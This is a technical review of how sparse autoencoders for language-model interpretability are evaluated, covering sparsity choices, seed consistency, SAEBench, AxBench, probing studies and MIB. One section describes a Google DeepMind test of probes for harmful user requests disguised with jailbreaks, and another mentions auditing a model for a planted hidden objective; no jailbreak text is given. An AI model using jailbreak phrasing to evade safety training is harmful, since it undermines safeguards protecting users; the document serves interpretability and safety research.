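Skipping tokens can also change which dictionary scores better. Two Qwen-Scope SAEs for layer 7 of Qwen3 8B have labelled L0s of 50 and 100. On all tokens, the sparser one scored slightly better, with an FVU of 1.02 against 1.10. After the researchers removed the 0.8 percent of activations with extreme lengths, the sparser one scored worse, with 0.24 against 0.21. The second comparison is fairer because the Qwen Team had trained these SAEs without such activations.

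Sequence length has a similar effect. A public SAE for Pythia-160M had an FVU of 0.024 on 128-token sequences, 0.063 on 512-token sequences and 0.119 on 2,049-token sequences. Its error outside PC1 hardly changed, going from 0.194 to 0.178. First tokens make up a smaller share of longer sequences, so there are fewer easily reconstructed outliers to improve the score.

### L0 is not a neutral choice

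Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that a low L0 can make an SAE learn the wrong directions. But papers often compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction against L0, as though any reasonably low L0 were equally valid.

Suppose half of all activations contain only concept A, and the other half contain both A and B. Each concept has a strength of 1, their directions are at right angles, and the SAE can use only one latent at a time. A correct dictionary has one latent for A and one for B. It reconstructs the first half perfectly but misses one concept in the second half, so its average squared error is 0.5. If the B latent instead points halfway between A and B, it matches the combination exactly and the error falls to zero, but the dictionary no longer has a latent for B.

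Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on artificial data containing 50 known concepts, of which 11 were active on average. They also built an SAE with the correct directions, limited it to an L0 of 5, and measured a squared error of 4.88. An SAE trained at the same L0 had an error of 2.73, but its latents mixed several concepts. On a plot of reconstruction against L0, the wrong dictionary would therefore look better. At an L0 of 11, training recovered the correct directions. At an L0 of 18, some latents mixed concepts again, though many remained correct.

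For real models, they used two indirect signs: performance on more than 100 sparse probing tasks, and how strongly directions in the dictionary line up with activations in general. If a latent stands for a single concept, its direction should overlap little with most activations, but a latent that mixes many concepts will overlap with more of them. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, probing was best at an L0 of about 200, just above the point where the second measure rose sharply.

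Most public dictionaries, including those in Llama Scope, Qwen-Scope and Gemma Scope 2, are sparser than that. They are not necessarily too sparse, because the best L0 could differ between models, layers and even latents. At an L0 of 750 in Gemma 2 2B, some latents seemed to get cleaner while others mixed more concepts. The artificial data also represents each concept as a single direction at right angles to the others, which real models may not do.

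The choice of L0 also affects comparisons between designs. On Gemma 2 2B, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs behaved similarly at low L0, but JumpReLU did much better at probing when L0 was high. Whether researchers find a tie or a clear winner can therefore depend on which L0 values they test.

### Training text and comparisons between suites

None of these experiments isolates the effect of training text. Noël changed the order of the text but not its content. It is encouraging that base-model Gemma Scope dictionaries worked almost as well on the chat model as dictionaries trained for it, but that earlier finding is based on prediction loss, which could hide the absence of a few concepts that matter only in conversations. Comparing Gemma Scope 2's chat and base dictionaries doesn't isolate the effect either, because both the model and the text differ. A clean test would be to train two SAEs on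 the same model from the same starting weights, one on web pages and one on chats, and score each on both kinds of text.

Released suites differ in many ways, so when their results differ, it is hard to tell why. Cho and colleagues studied latents that respond to a single word, since it is easy to check whether two such latents match. By one count, these were 46 times as common in Gemma Scope's dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B as in Llama Scope's for Llama 3.1 8B, but the two suites differ in model, tokenizer, training text, width and training method.

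The counting method is also a problem because it uses latents' values, and Llama Scope's developers changed how those values work when they replaced the TopK rule with a threshold after training. When Cho and colleagues searched by direction instead, they found 2,872 single-word latents in Llama Scope, all of which fired on the expected word at least once. The 46-fold gap is therefore weak evidence of what the dictionaries contain. Noël also tried to reproduce the value-based count for one layer of Gemma 2 2B and found fewer than half as many single-word latents as reported.

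Cho and colleagues next switched off the latents they had found by direction. In Llama Scope, the model's ranking of the expected word stayed close to its original level for 96 to 98 percent of latents, which suggests that other latents carried the same information. In Gemma Scope, the figure was 62 to 71 percent for the Gemma 2 models but 91 percent for Gemma 3 1B. The results vary so much within Gemma Scope that the suite a latent comes from is a poor guide to how it behaves.

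Comparisons within one model remove some of the differences, but two such comparisons gave opposite results. For 627 matched latents on two Gemma models, ablation had larger effects in BatchTopK dictionaries than in Gemma Scope's JumpReLU dictionaries. When Cho and colleagues held the layer and width fixed and changed only the activation rule, JumpReLU latents had larger effects than TopK latents. They conclude that something else in the training must explain the first result. That is plausible, but the second test covered only 142 latents in one layer and used TopK rather than BatchTopK.

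### Random seeds and consistency

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) measured how much the random seed matters by training SAEs on the same text in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other and counted a feature as shared if the encoder and decoder gave the same pairing, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both. Only about 30 percent of features were shared for SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, compared with 42 percent for SAEs with about 33,000 latents on Pythia-160M.

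Latents were less often shared between runs when dictionaries were wider or used more active latents, and more often shared after longer training. Even with nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35 percent of an SAE's latents appeared in no other run. Some of these had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.865 in a detection test, but its nearest counterpart in another SAE was unrelated. The absence of a latent from one dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

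The share of an SAE's latents that have a match in another run depends on the training method. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap for ReLU and Gated SAEs than for TopK SAEs on GPT-2. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also found more overlap for ReLU than for TopK, using a looser test that compares only decoder directions. In GPT-2, 78 percent of a ReLU SAE's latents had a match in another run, compared with 47 percent for TopK.

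Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, reply that researchers can achieve high consistency with good choices, and should report it alongside reconstruction and sparsity. Their score is the Pairwise Dictionary Mean Correlation Coefficient, or PW-MCC. It pairs the directions of two dictionaries one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity, and averages the result:

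    PW-MCC = (1/m) · Σ |cos(dᵢ, d′ᵢ)|

Here m is the number of latents, and dᵢ and d′ᵢ are the directions in pair i. TopK SAEs on language model activations reached about 0.80.

This conflicts with the 30 percent figure less than it may seem to, because PW-MCC averages the similarity of all pairs, while the 30 percent figure is the share of pairs with a similarity of at least 0.7. If two dictionaries have ten pairs, four with a similarity of 0.95 and six with 0.65, their PW-MCC is 0.77, but only 40 percent of the pairs reach the threshold. The two studies also used different models and dictionary sizes.

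Song and colleagues support their case with a theorem. If every activation is a sum of k directions from a fixed dictionary, and the data include enough different combinations, then any two dictionaries that reconstruct the data perfectly and meet a uniqueness condition must be the same, apart from the order and scale of their directions. Real SAEs don't reconstruct perfectly, and the theorem assumes a very large number of examples, 940,800 for 16 latents with 3 active at a time. In an artificial test of that size, Song and colleagues used only 50,000 examples, and TopK still recovered the true directions with a similarity of 0.97. They accept that high consistency in a real model is evidence that training converges but doesn't guarantee that the directions are unique.

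In the same test, a standard ReLU SAE scored 0.63. This is little better than chance, because the test has only eight dimensions and, by a rough calculation, two random sets of 16 directions would have a similarity of about 0.6. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, two random dictionaries with 65,536 latents would score only about 0.1, so a score of 0.80 there would be far above chance.

SAEs can also become more consistent between runs while getting worse. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* added a penalty on latent values to TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-1.4B. At the highest setting, the share of latents that recurred between two runs rose from 62.5 to 92.8 percent, but L0 fell from 64 to about 8 and error outside PC1 more than doubled. Consistency is therefore best compared at matched L0 and reconstruction. In GPT-2, a mild penalty raised sharing among the top 50 latents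 from 6.4 to 94.9 percent with almost no change in L0 or reconstruction, so in that case the gain in consistency was real.

Seeds also complicate the Gemma Scope results. Noël writes that no public suite contains dictionaries with the same starting weights, but Paulo and Belrose report learning from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope had the same seed. If they are right, Gemma Scope dictionaries of the same width may agree more than dictionaries from independent runs would. Researchers might also be able to repeat Noël's shared-position experiment on them without training anything new.

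### Which mismatches matter most

The studies use different scales, so any ranking is rough. The best criterion is probably whether a mismatch reversed a comparison, followed by how far it moved a score.

| Mismatch | Largest clear effect | Reversed a comparison? |
|---|---|---|
| Including or skipping tokens with extreme activations | Qwen-Scope's FVU changed from 1.02 to 0.24 | yes |
| Raw effect or effect per unit of edit | ratio of trained to untrained latents changed from 0.68 to 1.69 | yes |
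| L0 below the correct value | a correct dictionary had 1.8 times the error of a wrong one | yes, on artificial data |
| Sequence length | FVU rose fivefold for the same SAE | not tested |
| Token where the effect is measured | interaction fell from 11.9 to 2.4 percent of variance | not tested |

The first two are also the cheapest to fix, since researchers only need to rescore existing dictionaries. A different L0 requires retraining.

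Seeds can't be ranked on this scale. Changing the seed changes which latents a dictionary learns, but these studies don't show how often it would reverse a comparison between two designs. Seeds matter most for claims about individual latents and least for averages over a whole dictionary. Training text can't be ranked either until someone varies it alone.

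## Benchmarks that compare interpretability methods

Researchers can avoid many of these mismatches by training every dictionary the same way and scoring them all with the same code. Karvonen and colleagues did both for SAEBench. They included eight evaluations because they knew of no single metric that captures what people want from an SAE.

| Evaluation | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | how much of the model's prediction quality survives reconstruction, at a given L0 |
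| Automated interpretability | whether a language model can use its description of a latent to pick out the texts that activate it |
| Sparse probing | whether a few latents are enough to detect a known concept |
| Feature absorption | how much specific latents take over from a general one, tested on first letters |
| RAVEL | whether swapping latents changes one fact about a city or person and leaves other facts alone |
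| Unlearning | whether suppressing latents removes dangerous biology knowledge and nothing else |
| Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) | whether removing latents stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) | whether removing one concept's latents affects only that concept's classifier |

On a consumer graphics card, all eight take a little under two hours per SAE, after about two and a half hours of one-time preparation.

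The interpretability test is a form of detection. GPT-4o-mini describes a latent, then looks at 14 texts (ten random and four that activate the latent) and guesses which ones activate it. A judge that always answered "no" would be right about 71 percent of the time, so these scores aren't comparable with those from a test with equal numbers of random and activating texts.

For unlearning, Karvonen and colleagues look for latents that fire often on biology texts but rarely on Wikipedia, and set them to a negative value whenever they fire. They try several settings and keep those where the model still correctly answers over 99 percent of the unrelated questions it got right before. The score depends on the lowest accuracy on dangerous biology questions among those settings. They could use only one of the existing unlearning tests because Gemma 2 2B did too poorly on the others.

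### Sparse probing and RAVEL

SAEBench's sparse probing has 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising a profession in a biography, the language of a speech or the topic of a news story. For each task, Karvonen and colleagues:

1. run 4,000 texts through the model and the SAE, and average each latent's value over each text
2. pick the latents whose averages differ most between texts with the concept and texts without it
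3. train a simple classifier on the top one, two or five latents
4. measure its accuracy on 1,000 new texts

Suppose latent A averages 2.0 on French texts and 0.1 on others, while latent B averages 3.0 on French texts and 2.5 on others. The differences are 1.9 and 0.5, so the classifier uses A, although B is more active on French.

RAVEL tests whether an SAE keeps related facts apart. The name stands for Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models, and the dataset contains prompts about entities such as cities and Nobel Prize winners. The goal might be to make the model believe that Paris is in Japan but still know that Parisians speak French:

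1. Encode the activations at "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE.
2. Learn from 7,000 examples which latents to copy from one entity to the other.
3. Copy those latents from Tokyo to Paris, decode the result and put it back into the model.
4. Check whether the model now names Japan as the country and still names French as the language.

The score is the average of two success rates, one for changing the intended fact and one for preserving the others. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5 because it would preserve all the other facts without changing the intended one. A supervised method that also learned its own directions scored 0.87, a rough indication of what is achievable.

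### SCR and TPP

SCR starts with a classifier that has learned a misleading cue. In one version, all the professors in its training biographies are men and all the nurses are women, so it uses gender to help tell the professions apart. Karvonen and colleagues then:

1. measure the classifier's accuracy on biographies where both professions include men and women
2. train another classifier to recognise gender, and find the latents that contribute most to its decisions
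3. remove those latents' contributions from the activations
4. run the original classifier on the edited activations, without retraining it

The score compares the improvement with the largest one they could expect:

    SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

If removing an SAE's gender latents raises a profession classifier's accuracy from 60 to 80 percent, and an unbiased classifier reaches 95 percent, the spurious correlation removal (SCR) score is 20/35, or 0.57. An SAE scores well if it represents gender in separate latents. If those latents also carry information about professions, removing them also removes evidence the classifier should use.

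TPP extends this to data without a built-in bias. Karvonen and colleagues train a classifier for each of several classes, such as accountants, architects and dentists, and find the latents that help each one most. They remove one class's latents at a time and test every classifier:

    TPP = average accuracy lost by the targeted classifier − average accuracy lost by the others

If removing the dentist latents lowers the dentist classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the other classifiers' accuracy by 2, the difference is 18 points. TPP averages such differences over all classes.

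The main results for both metrics come from removing 20 latents, few enough for a person to reasonably inspect. Removing a concept is a stricter test than steering because it requires finding all of the concept's latents, while a few are often enough to steer a model. Later tests have raised doubts about both metrics.

### What the matched SAEs showed

The SAEBench suite contains over 200 SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. They cover seven designs (ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka and P-annealing, which modifies the loss) and three widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Each SAE was trained on the same 500 million tokens.

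Without this matching, differences in training budget could be mistaken for differences in design. Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs were trained on at least eight times as many tokens as SAEBench's, so if one of them beat a SAEBench Matryoshka SAE, the extra training might be the reason. Many of the scores also rise or fall with L0, so Karvonen and colleagues advise anyone with a new design to train several SAEs with L0 values between 20 and 200, along with comparable baselines. Their own comparison between widths is less closely matched, because the wider SAEs used more compute on the same number of tokens.

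The main result is that the SAEs with the best reconstruction were not the best at separating concepts. At L0 below 100, Matryoshka SAEs came fifth out of seven for loss recovered, behind BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and Gated. But at L0 between 40 and 200, they did best on five other metrics: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. At higher L0 this advantage often disappeared, and wide ReLU SAEs had the best scores of all for probing with a single latent.

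Larger dictionaries generally had better loss recovered and interpretability scores, but absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. SCR got worse for most designs and better for Matryoshka. Karvonen and colleagues suspect feature splitting is the cause. If a large dictionary divides gender among many specialised latents, removing 20 of them leaves much of the concept intact, whereas a Matryoshka SAE has to keep some general latents. They checked whether 20 latents were too small a share of a large dictionary, but the decline persisted when they removed more. The explanation fits ReLU SAEs less well, because their SCR scores, the lowest of any design, also improved between 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

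SCR was the ablation test in which Matryoshka SAEs had no advantage on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think such a small model may not represent professions and demographics well enough for the test to work. That is plausible, but the two models also differ in family and training data, so the comparison can't confirm that size is the reason. Anyone who benchmarked only on the small model, which takes much less compute, would have missed one of SAEBench's clearest results.

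Karvonen and colleagues do not combine the metrics into an overall score. The metrics have different scales and noise levels, and users want different things, so any weights would be arbitrary. Suppose SAE A has a loss recovered of 0.98 and an SCR of 0.20, and SAE B has 0.96 and 0.35. With equal weights, B scores higher, 0.655 to 0.590. If loss recovered counts for 90 percent, A scores higher, 0.902 to 0.899. Separate scores let a researcher who needs to remove a concept choose B, and one who needs accurate reconstructions choose A.

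Small differences in these scores may mean little. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider SAEBench too noisy to detect small improvements in design, and sparse probing barely separates the designs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* used the SAEBench suite for probing on its own, larger set of tasks. Newer designs did slightly better on average, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### AxBench and the case for prompting

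SAEBench can identify the best SAE for a purpose, but that SAE may still be worse than a simpler tool. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that other methods beat SAEs on several of SAEBench's tasks. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) directly compares SAEs with such methods on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

The benchmark has 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in each of two models. Language models write texts with and without each concept. Some of the texts without it are made difficult by using a related word in another sense. In the detection task, each method rates how strongly a text expresses the concept. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept gets a higher rating than a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

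In the steering task, each method tries to make the model work the concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. A language model grades the answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

    score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, while any zero makes the score zero. A method therefore can't score well by filling the answer with the concept and ignoring the question. For methods that edit activations, Wu and colleagues try 14 steering strengths on half of the instructions, then score the best one on the other half.

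| Method | How it works | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | asks a language model to include the concept, or to rate it | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | trains a small set of extra weights on texts with the concept | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | trains one direction to both detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
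| SAE, latent chosen by label | uses the latent whose public label names the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen by data | uses the latent that best separates the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | looks only at which words a text contains | 0.914 | not possible |

Prompting was the best steering method on average, and its lead was greater on the larger model. Its score rose from about 0.71 on the 2B model to 1.07 on the 9B model, while the SAEs' score stayed near 0.17. At one layer of the 2B model, however, a fine-tuning method called LoReFT scored slightly higher than prompting (0.701 versus 0.698).

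A method based only on word counts, using nothing from inside the model, scored 0.914 on detection. The texts must therefore contain words that make the concepts easy to detect, so a high detection score is weak evidence that a method has found the model's own representation of a concept.

AxBench takes its concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents. If a label is wrong, the SAE is tested on a concept that its latent doesn't represent, while the supervised methods learn the concept from 144 examples. Wu and colleagues accept that the SAEs' poor results partly reflect the labels. Using data instead of labels to choose latents fixed most of the problem for detection but didn't improve steering, so a latent that detects a concept well may still be poor at producing it.

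### Better latents for steering

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underestimated SAEs. They labelled latents using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent and tag, they measured how well the share of tokens on which the latent fired predicted the tag. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents that seemed unlikely to steer the model, then kept the 50 best matches.

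With the latents Jørgensen and Hansen selected, SAE steering on Gemma 2 9B came close to AxBench's LoRA score on several forums, though prompting still did better. When they tested 100 random latents with Neuronpedia's labels, the results were similar to AxBench's, so their testing procedure doesn't explain the improvement. Better labels don't fully explain it either, because the selected latents also steered better than random ones when both sets kept their Neuronpedia labels.

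This is good evidence that some latents steer far better than the typical one, but weaker evidence that SAEs match LoRA. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench and didn't run LoRA on their own topics. Prompting scored higher on their topics than on Neuronpedia's labels, possibly because forum tags are simpler, and LoRA might have scored higher on them too. They also compared the best matches from each forum with an average over randomly sampled concepts. This selection only helps someone whose topic, such as baseball, is among the best matches.

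The two papers also disagree about AxBench's procedure. Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one steering strength for all latents, and say their own method differs because it chooses a strength for each latent. Wu and colleagues write that in AxBench they chose the strength separately for each concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting a somewhat unfair baseline, since developers train chat models to follow prompts. They describe steering with latents as controlled damage to the model, which makes it unattractive for products but useful in research. If strengthening a latent labeled "baseball" reliably makes the model talk about baseball, the label is probably not just an accident of one dataset.

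### Probes for known concepts

The main experiment in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* uses SAEs to train probes that detect concepts, a task people already do without SAEs. The researchers collected 113 binary classification datasets, covering subjects from grammatical errors to front-page headlines, and used Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 9B and Llama Scope for Llama 3.1 8B. They trained simple classifiers on 16 or 128 SAE latents and compared them with five standard methods applied directly to the activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

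Someone who tries many SAEs and reports the one with the best test score will often seem to beat the baseline by luck. To prevent this, the researchers chose methods before seeing the test data, as a practitioner would have to. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best score on separate validation data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, and compared the test scores. With plenty of balanced data, they chose the SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and including it as an option slightly lowered the average test score.

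The researchers had expected SAEs to help more when data are poor, because a classifier that can use only a few meaningful latents has less opportunity to learn noise. They tested training sets with as few as two examples, very unequal classes, or up to half the labels wrong. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions, and they often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all.

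An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes, and the researchers looked for the reason. Their own probes used only a text's last token, while Anthropic had taken each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. When they tried Anthropic's method on 60 of their datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent, but their baseline still used only the last token. Against an added baseline that learns which tokens to attend to, the share fell to 8.7 percent, so more than half of the apparent wins had come from giving the SAE probes information that the original baseline lacked.

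Anthropic had also let its baseline use the whole text, by taking the highest value that each number in the activation reached anywhere in it. This works badly because a single number in an activation rarely means anything, so a baseline can be treated the same way as the SAE and still be too weak. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against explaining every disagreement between papers this way, because the studies also differ in their models, data and selection of latents.

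### Google DeepMind's negative results

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, described a similar test on a practical task, detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts to Gemma 2 9B, some disguised with jailbreaks, which are phrases meant to get around a model's safety training. They tested the probes on other datasets with new jailbreaks, and with harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for a dangerous sentence to be put in capital letters.

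They had expected a probe on a few latents to generalise better than an ordinary linear probe, which can pick up accidental patterns anywhere in the activation. Instead, the linear probe generalised better, with an AUROC of 0.999 on the new data. Probes on five or more latents were almost perfect on familiar data but did worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chats narrowed the gap without closing it. Part of the problem was lost information, since even a full probe did 0.04 to 0.05 worse on new data when it used the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation.

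SAEs did help the team find flaws in the training data, though the scores do not show this. While looking at the most useful latents, they noticed one for question marks and realised that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. They removed this and other accidental clues, which also stopped the linear probe from learning them. An SAE therefore contributed to the linear probe's score, although the study of 113 datasets found that simpler methods can reveal such clues too.

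Because the baseline scored 0.999, the test could show that SAEs did worse but had almost no room to show that they did better. The team knew that one task was weak evidence. It made SAE research a lower priority because of several negative results, including AxBench's, and the shortage of clear successes.

These failures are less independent than they look. AxBench, the 113-dataset study and DeepMind's test all relied on the first Gemma Scope, so a weakness particular to its SAEs could have affected all three. Some of the same people also worked on SAEBench, the 113-dataset study and DeepMind's test. The 113-dataset study also used Llama Scope, which reduces its dependence on Gemma Scope somewhat, but none of the three main comparisons used the Matryoshka SAEs that did best at separating concepts in SAEBench.

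### Detecting known concepts and finding unknown ones

Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher who helped supervise SAEBench, objected to the conclusions that DeepMind's team drew. Marks argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce better probes. In Marks's view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which could be false however good the SAE is. Neel Nanda, a member of the DeepMind team, replied that SAEs have to be useful for tasks people care about. Nanda would have accepted a small gap, but thought the actual gap suggested that the SAEs had failed to find the right concept.

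Marks's argument weakens the case against SAEs as descriptions of a model. Even if the argument is correct, a linear probe is the better choice for anyone who needs a detector and has labelled examples.

Marks sees more promise in cases where people know about a misleading cue but have no data that isolates it. SHIFT has a person read the labels of the latents that a biased classifier depends on and remove those about gender. SCR automates SHIFT, but it picks the latents with a classifier trained on gender labels, so it doesn't test the situation Marks considers most important. SHIFT's best-known example is also weaker evidence for the method than it was, because deleting gendered words from the biographies works well too. Marks accepts that the task was easier than it had seemed.

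Probes can't find concepts that nobody thought to look for, because someone has to name the concept and label examples first. Lamsiyah and colleagues also treat exploratory discovery as a use that probing results don't rule out. In the 113-dataset study, for example, one latent fired on ungrammatical sentences in a well-known grammar dataset and often disagreed with the official labels. Three language models then judged 1,000 of the sentences, and by majority vote a quarter of the labels were wrong. On mislabelled sentences, the latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression trained on the faulty labels.

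Discovery methods also need baselines. Logistic regression had also flagged many of the mislabelled sentences. In an exercise where teams searched for a model's hidden objective, Marks reports that a semantic search of the training data was a good baseline. Discovery is harder to score than detection because a benchmark needs an answer key, and nobody can write one for concepts they haven't thought of. Researchers can plant a secret in a model and see who finds it, but a planted secret may be easier or harder to find than a natural one.

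### MIB's two tracks

Most of these benchmarks concern single concepts. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), also tests methods for finding whole circuits. It uses four tasks: completing sentences about John and Mary, two-digit arithmetic, simple questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B.

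Every prompt comes with a fixed counterfactual, a changed version of the prompt that supplies replacement activations. Mueller and colleagues fix the counterfactuals because they partly define the task. For instance, if the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, a circuit only has to rank the right name above a random name.

In the circuit track, each method produces circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the model's connections to all of them. Mueller and colleagues calculate the faithfulness f of each, using the version that subtracts the fully ablated model's score, and combine the results in two ways:

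    CPR = ∫ f(k) dk            (higher is better)
    CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk      (zero is best)

Here k is the circuit's share of the connections. CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is higher for circuits that do the task better, even when they outperform the full model. CMD, the circuit–model distance, is lower for circuits that behave more like the full model, including its mistakes. A perfect copy of the model would get a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. A method whose circuits have a faithfulness of 0.5 over half of the range of k and 1.5 over the other half would also get a CPR of 1, but its CMD would be 0.5.

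The best method on average was a form of attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much the answer would change if a connection carried its counterfactual value. For the John and Mary sentences in GPT-2 small, its CMD was 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. Measuring each connection's effect exactly was slightly better there, at 0.02, but in Qwen 2.5 0.5B it scored 0.49, far worse than attribution patching's 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they could run the exact method on too few examples, and that effects measured one connection at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. Methods that used counterfactual activations to find circuits also beat those that used averages, partly because MIB scores circuits with counterfactual activations too.

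The other track tests whether a method can find one variable of a proposed algorithm inside the activations. For addition, the variable might be whether a 1 is carried. The model gets 17 + 25, which needs a carry, and 30 + 47, which doesn't. If researchers copy only this variable's value from the second sum into the first, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

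Mueller and colleagues compared distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns its own directions for each variable, with methods that select from existing neurons or SAE latents. For the answer to science questions in Gemma 2 2B, DAS averaged 88 percent across layers, neurons 82 and Gemma Scope latents 70. At each method's best layer, neurons scored highest at 99 percent, DAS reached 94 and SAE latents 89. For carrying in Llama 3.1 8B, DAS averaged 54 percent, neurons 47 and Llama Scope latents 38. The comparison is fairer to SAEs than most because every method could use the same training data to find the variable. SAE latents still had no general advantage over neurons.

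MIB can only test variables that someone has proposed. This track also leaves out examples that the model gets wrong, so a method that explains the model's mistakes well would get no credit for it.

### Leaderboards and newer benchmarks

MIB has public leaderboards with hidden test data, so researchers can't tune their methods to the answers. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe a competition that used MIB in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. Only four teams entered, with ten methods, and the leaderboards stayed open afterwards. Averaging several circuit-finding methods raised CPR on the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small to 2.43, from 1.85 for the attribution method that did best on average in the original comparison.

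Arad and colleagues write that all the circuit submissions matched or beat the strongest baselines, but their own results are more mixed. A method that scores whole paths through the model had an excellent CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 small but a poor 0.57 in Qwen 2.5 0.5B. Several methods have results only for the two smallest models. With so few entries and so many gaps, the leaderboard is better for checking a particular claim than for establishing which method is best.

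Using artificial data in SynthSAEBench (2026), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found, as in SAEBench, that better reconstruction did not always mean better quality. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the true features best despite poor reconstruction, and this held when they varied how strongly the features were correlated and how deep their hierarchy was. The Matching Pursuit SAE, which picks latents one at a time, had the best reconstruction but learned worse features. When the true features overlapped more, its reconstruction improved but the features it learned got worse. These results make Matryoshka's lead in SAEBench more credible and weaken the case for ranking designs by reconstruction.

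SAEs also did worse than probes here. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treated each latent as a detector for its closest true feature and calculated F1, which is high only if a detector has few false alarms and few misses. The best SAEs reached about 0.88, while logistic regression averaged 0.974 on the most common features. The SAEs had 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, so not every feature could have its own latent. But each feature in this data is a single direction, and the SAEs still detected these features less well than probes did. When an SAE does worse than a probe on a real model, as in DeepMind's test, the model may well represent the concept cleanly and the SAE may have failed to learn it.

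## Tests of whether the benchmarks work

Even when researchers match two dictionaries perfectly, the test they use to score them may measure the wrong thing. They can check the test by scoring a null baseline, which is something deliberately meaningless that ought to do badly, such as a dictionary made of random numbers. If it does about as well as a trained dictionary, a high score is no evidence that training found anything. Researchers can also use artificial data, where they know the right answer, or repeat the test to see whether the score changes.

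### Dictionaries for models that learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model and trained ordinary SAEs on it. A model with random weights knows nothing about language, so its SAE can't find learned concepts. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

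- the ordinary trained model
- a model whose weights are all random, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights
- a similar random model that keeps the trained vectors for each token
- the model as it was before training began
- a control, which is the trained model with a fresh random vector for every token, so that two occurrences of one word have nothing in common

A version of Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 latents per SAE, and the labels were scored by fuzzing. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, scores for the trained model and the three random ones overlapped, while the control's scores were close to chance. Reconstruction scores for the random models were also closer to the trained model's than to the control's. The gap between trained and random was wider in the smallest models. Training second versions of some of the SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million gave similar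 results.

A random network can produce this result because it preserves much of the structure in its input. Suppose a token's vector is 2 units of one direction and 3 of another, and the network multiplies it by a random matrix W:

    W·(2d₁ + 3d₂) = 2(W·d₁) + 3(W·d₂)

The directions are new, but the result is still a sum of two parts in the same amounts, which an SAE can learn. Real networks also have nonlinear steps. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that passing word vectors through a random two-layer network made them look sparser, so random networks may also add some of this structure. They leave open which effect matters more.

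An SAE for a random model can therefore have a latent for the word "Paris", and the label "the word Paris" predicts very well where it fires. To check whether the latents were this simple, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation spreads over different tokens:

    entropy = −Σ p(t) · log₂ p(t)

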